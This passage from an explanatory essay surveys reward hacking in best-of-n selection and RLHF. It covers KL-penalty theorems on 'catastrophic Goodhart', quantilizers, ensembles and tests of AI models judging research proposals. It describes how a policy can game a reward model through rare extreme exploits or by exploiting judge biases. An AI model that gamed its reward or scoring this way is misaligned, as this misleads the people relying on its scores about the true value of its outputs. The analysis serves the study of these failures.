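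The overestimates can also build up over a series of decisions. Suppose a program faces ten decisions in a row, each with three actions whose true value is 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. At the last decision, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The program includes that estimate when it values the actions at the decision before, so the highest estimate there averages 1.7. By the time it works back to the first decision, the highest estimate averages 8.5.

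Hado van Hasselt proposed a remedy in *Double Q-learning* (2010). The program learns two sets of estimates from separate experience, and uses one to pick the best action and the other to value it. An error that made an action look best in the first set does not affect its estimate in the second, so the second estimate is right on average. With three actions whose true value is 0, it averages 0 instead of 0.85.

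Double estimation can instead underestimate the value of the best action, because the second estimate is unbiased for the action the program picked, which may not be the best one. In Smith and Winkler's example with a gap of 1 between options, the second estimate would average 0.32 below the best option's value.

A planner could copy the method by choosing a plan with one model and reporting the score from another. The reported score would be less inflated, but the planner would still choose the same plan. The two models' errors also have to be independent, and models trained on the same data will tend to overrate the same plans. The best-looking of 100 equally good speculative projects is typically overrated by a factor of 76. If the two models shared three quarters of their error variance on each project, the second model would still overrate it by a factor of about 26.

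### A penalty for straying from a base policy

Developers of language models mostly rely on a different safeguard. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they adjust a trained language model, the *base policy*, to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. The safeguard is to penalize the new policy for behaving differently from the base policy, because the reward model is more reliable on the kinds of output it was trained on.

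The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the new policy produces output x with probability P(x) and the base policy produces it with probability Q(x), then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the new policy often produces outputs that the base policy almost never would. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for the best of 100 and only 5.9 for the best of 1,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking* notes that best-of-n and RLHF with a cap on KL divergence are asymptotically equivalent, so results about one are relevant to the other.

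In RLHF, training looks for the policy that maximizes

average score − β × D(P‖Q),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues asked whether this prevents reward hacking when the score V is the sum of a true value μ and an error X. Their theorems about choosing at random above a threshold appeared earlier. Four others deal with the KL penalty, and they too depend on the tail of the errors.

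Theorem 1 says that a heavy-tailed score can rise without limit at almost no cost in divergence. For any heavy-tailed distribution Q, any target M and any ε > 0, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and D(P‖Q) < ε. The proof leaves Q almost unchanged but gives outcomes above a high threshold t a total probability of c/t. The mean rises by at least about c, because those outcomes are all above t. The divergence is at most about

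(c/t) × ln(1/Q(X > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the product shrinks to zero as t rises.

Suppose the base policy's scores follow a power law with a tail index of 1.5 and a minimum of 1, so they average 3. In the table, c is 10.

| Threshold for an extreme output | How often the new policy produces one | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
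|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 30 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 0.00008 |

In the last row, the new policy behaves like the base policy 99,999 times out of 100,000, yet its average score is 11 times as high.

Theorem 2 shows that this is impossible with light tails. If Q is light-tailed and the divergence is bounded, the mean of P is bounded too, and it approaches the mean of Q as the divergence approaches zero. The highest mean for a given divergence comes from multiplying each outcome's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the mean by m requires a divergence of m²/2. Raising it by 30 would therefore require a divergence of 450, and a divergence of 0.006 would raise it by only 0.11.

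Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues show that some choice of next-token probabilities can produce any distribution over finished texts. Therefore, if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M and any positive ε, some policy has an average score above M and a divergence from the base policy below ε.

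Together, the three theorems imply what Kwa and colleagues call *catastrophic Goodhart*. If true values are light-tailed and errors make the scores heavy-tailed, then as the divergence goes to zero, the average score can grow without limit (Theorem 3) while the average true value cannot rise above the base policy's (Theorem 2). The errors need not be independent of the true values.

Theorem 4 gives the favorable case. If μ and X are independent and light-tailed, μ has no upper limit, and the scores have a continuous distribution, then the average true value under the best policy grows without limit as β falls toward zero.

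Suppose the true value μ and the error X are normally distributed, with standard deviations τ and σ. The best policy multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(V/β), which is e^(μ/β) × e^(X/β). Because μ and X are independent, the first factor raises the average true value by τ²/β and the second raises the average error by σ²/β. True value therefore accounts for τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the increase in the average score, the same shrinkage factor as before. Optimization still helps, but a planner that measured the improvement by the scores would overestimate it.

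Theorems 1 and 3 show that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the score and the divergence will more likely both grow, and the true value may grow too. They worry more about the common practice of adjusting β to hold the divergence near a target. Once the average score is large, a policy can raise it further at the same divergence by making its rare exploits more extreme, while its ordinary outputs get worse.

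### Tests on open reward models

Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They tested two open models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They gave the models 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also had Starling score 16,000 short texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat.

The small model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, since one outlier suggested a heavy tail but another test was consistent with a light one. Kwa and colleagues concluded that Starling's scores are probably light-tailed for realistic text, because Llama is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

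Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also used a search algorithm to find token sequences that Starling scores very highly. The best sequence scored only about 2.6 points above Llama's average, and Llama would almost never write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would raise the average score by 0.026, at a divergence of 13.35. Taking the best of about 1.7 million ordinary outputs would give the same divergence.

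These results are reassuring about the two models tested but are weak evidence about reward models in general. If one output in 100,000 received an absurdly high score, a sample of 16,000 would have an 85% chance of containing none. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tail of the scores and had to infer the tail of the errors from it.

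The assumption that errors are independent of the true value is the larger problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that optimizing against small reward models eventually made outputs worse, which Theorem 4 rules out if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value, because whatever earns an undeserved high score may also make the output worse. For instance, the ambition of a plan to reach every household in a month might both raise its score and cause it to fail.

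### Bounded scores

Capping every score prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If no output can score more than B, an exploit that a policy produces with probability p adds at most pB to the policy's expected score, so rare exploits add little.

The cap has to apply to each output. If developers instead cap the *average* score, the penalty encourages occasional extreme exploits. Once the average is near the cap, the policy gains most by reducing its divergence from the base policy. It can diverge least while keeping the average high by behaving like the base policy most of the time and occasionally using an extreme exploit.

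Capping is harmless in some settings. Researchers who train programs to play Atari games routinely limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. But capping causes a problem when rewards are heavy-tailed, as profits are in Kwa and colleagues' example of an agent that trades stocks. With capped rewards, the agent would have no incentive to distinguish the largest gains and losses from smaller ones that also reach the cap. Capping would cause the same problem for the planner, because a few projects may account for much of the good it can do.

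Replacing scores with pairwise comparisons has a similar drawback. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge a method by its *win rate*, meaning how often people would prefer its output in a head-to-head comparison. They find that best-of-n is still open to reward hacking by this measure, and they offer a variant that provably removes it. Win rate is a sensible goal for chatbot answers, which people mostly judge by comparison, but it ignores the size of each win. A plan that is certain to be worth 2 always beats a typical plan worth 1. A plan with a 40% chance of being worth 100, and otherwise worth nothing, beats the typical plan only 40% of the time, even though its expected value is 40.

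### Pessimistic scoring with ensembles

Another approach is to lower the scores of plans for which the model's estimates are uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* does this for best-of-n using *pessimism*, the reinforcement learning principle of valuing an uncertain option near the low end of its plausible range.

A planner can measure the uncertainty by training an *ensemble* of several models and checking how much they disagree. It might then score each plan by the lowest estimate, or by the average minus some multiple of the spread. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking* lists ensembles among the remedies researchers have tried, with varying success.

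Disagreement among models reveals only the errors they do not share. Suppose ten models each have the usual speculative error, typically a factor of 5.6, and three quarters of its variance on each plan is common to all ten. Their scores for a plan will typically differ from their average by a factor of only about 2.4, so a planner that relies on this spread will greatly overestimate the scores' accuracy. The lowest of the ten scores will typically be 3.8 times below the average, but the right discount for a speculative estimate of 100 is a factor of 15.

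If the models disagreed equally about every plan, taking the lowest score would divide all the scores by about the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. Taking the lowest score helps when the models disagree more about plans whose estimates have larger errors. This is plausible for plans unlike anything in the training data, because the models have to extrapolate and may do so differently. However, the planner will also reject unfamiliar plans that are very good. As with ranking charities by a low percentile, the objection is that a wide range may come from a real chance of a large benefit.

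### Sampling from the top fraction

A planner can also limit how hard it searches. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer* in 2016. It takes the options that a base policy might produce, ranks them by estimated value, and picks one at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the highest.

Choosing from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of any option by at most 1/q, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under the base policy. This guarantee needs no assumption about the errors. If one plan in a million from the base policy is disastrous, a planner that samples from the top 5% has at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of picking a disastrous one, even if the scoring model gives disastrous plans the highest scores. A KL penalty gives no such guarantee because it limits an average over all outputs, which still allows the rare, extreme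 exploits in Theorem 1.

The next table applies quantilizers to the same plans as the best-of-n table.

| Fraction sampled | Largest possible increase in harm | Average true value, no gross errors | Average true value, 5% gross errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10 times | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Top 5% | 20 times | 10 | 9.0 |
| Top 3% | 33 times | 13 | 9.6 |
| Top 1% | 100 times | 19 | 5.0 |
| Top 0.1% | 1,000 times | 38 | 3.7 |

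With gross errors, sampling from the top 3% does better than picking the best of any number of candidates in the earlier table. Without them, the same caution yields only 13, while the best of 1,000 would be worth 34. The planner also has to choose q without knowing the error rate exactly, and setting q to 1% already loses most of the benefit. A quantilizer is still less effective than ranking by adjusted value, which reaches about 14 here but requires a prior and an error model.

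A cap on scores acts as a kind of quantilizer. If the planner caps every estimate at 20 and breaks ties at random, it samples from the top 2.3% of plans by estimate, which are worth 9.5 on average.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the base policy. If people wrote the plans, few are likely to be disastrous, but most will be ordinary. The factors also multiply over a series of choices. After three choices from the top 5%, a particular sequence of plans can be 20³, or 8,000, times as likely as under the base policy.

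### When people carried out AI-generated ideas

All these remedies depend on how good the initial scores are. There is some evidence from scientific research, where AI models now propose projects that people can carry out.

Si and colleagues compared research ideas before and after execution in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned each of 43 expert researchers an idea from either another expert or a language model. The researchers carried out the projects, and reviewers scored the results. The changes in score come from a summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

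| Measure | Change for AI ideas | Change for experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before execution, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective than the experts' ideas, giving them average scores of 6.00 and 4.83. After execution, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the experts' ideas 4.78, though this difference could be due to chance.

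Part of the drop may come from how the AI ideas were selected. For each topic, the system generated 4,000 rough ideas, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament judged by a language model, so the AI ideas were the winners of a large search. Selection by itself would inflate only the scores used to choose the ideas, and the figures above come from human reviewers. But the reviewers' scores would also be inflated, and later fall, if the reviewers and the ranking model shared some errors, for instance if both gave too much credit to ideas that sound new.

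The reviewers also had to guess whether an idea would work before it was executed, but had experimental results afterwards. The same was true for the experts' ideas, whose scores fell much less. The study dates from June 2025, and current models may produce better ideas.

### How well AI models judge research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the scoring step separately. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident of the scores and rated one proposal at least two points above the other. AI models had to say which proposal that researcher preferred.

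The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The remaining models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest. When it scored each proposal separately, as a planner with thousands of candidates would, it reached 58%.

If scores and true values are both normal, the chance of ordering a random pair correctly is

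½ + arcsin(√w)/π,

where w is the shrinkage factor. We can use this to translate accuracy into a discount, with the planner's usual prior.

| Accuracy on pairs | Shrinkage factor | Adjusted value of an estimate of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| 69% | 0.32 | 6.7 |
| 77% | 0.56 | 18 |

The planner's speculative estimates would order 69% of random pairs correctly, and its well-studied estimates 85%. A model at 60% would be a worse guide than the speculative estimates, and a score of 100 from it would barely distinguish a plan from an average one, which is worth 1.9. This comparison is rough because the pairs in TASTE have unusually large gaps, which makes them easier to order than random pairs, while noise in the researchers' preferences lowers the measured accuracy of a model that judges well.

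Some of the models' errors were systematic. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%. A planner that searched for high scores would exploit this sort of bias by producing plans that restate the request very well.

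Readers of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* questioned its comparison of models with researchers. The researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores, but the models had not. Before these discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. One of the paper's authors accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

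Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

Other tests suggest that models are better at designing a study than at choosing one. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses in which AI's "experimental research taste" already exceeds an expert baseline. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched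 the broad directions of the field but fell far behind in concrete approaches and expected success.

Choosing the question matters more for a planner, because it accounts for most of the difference in value between projects. It is also hard to test. TASTE measures agreement with researchers' opinions, and *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels its 1,099 machine-learning proposals with conference reviewers' scores. A model could match either set of judgments perfectly and still share the reviewers' mistakes, including those that Si and colleagues found when people carried out the ideas.

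Research proposals are also only a stand-in for plans judged by their benefit per dollar. Vivalt's forecasting test and GiveWell's trial of AI critics are still the closest evidence on such plans. A planner that builds its own scoring model would need to carry out some of its highest-scoring plans and a random sample of all its plans to measure how fast the scores become unreliable as they rise.
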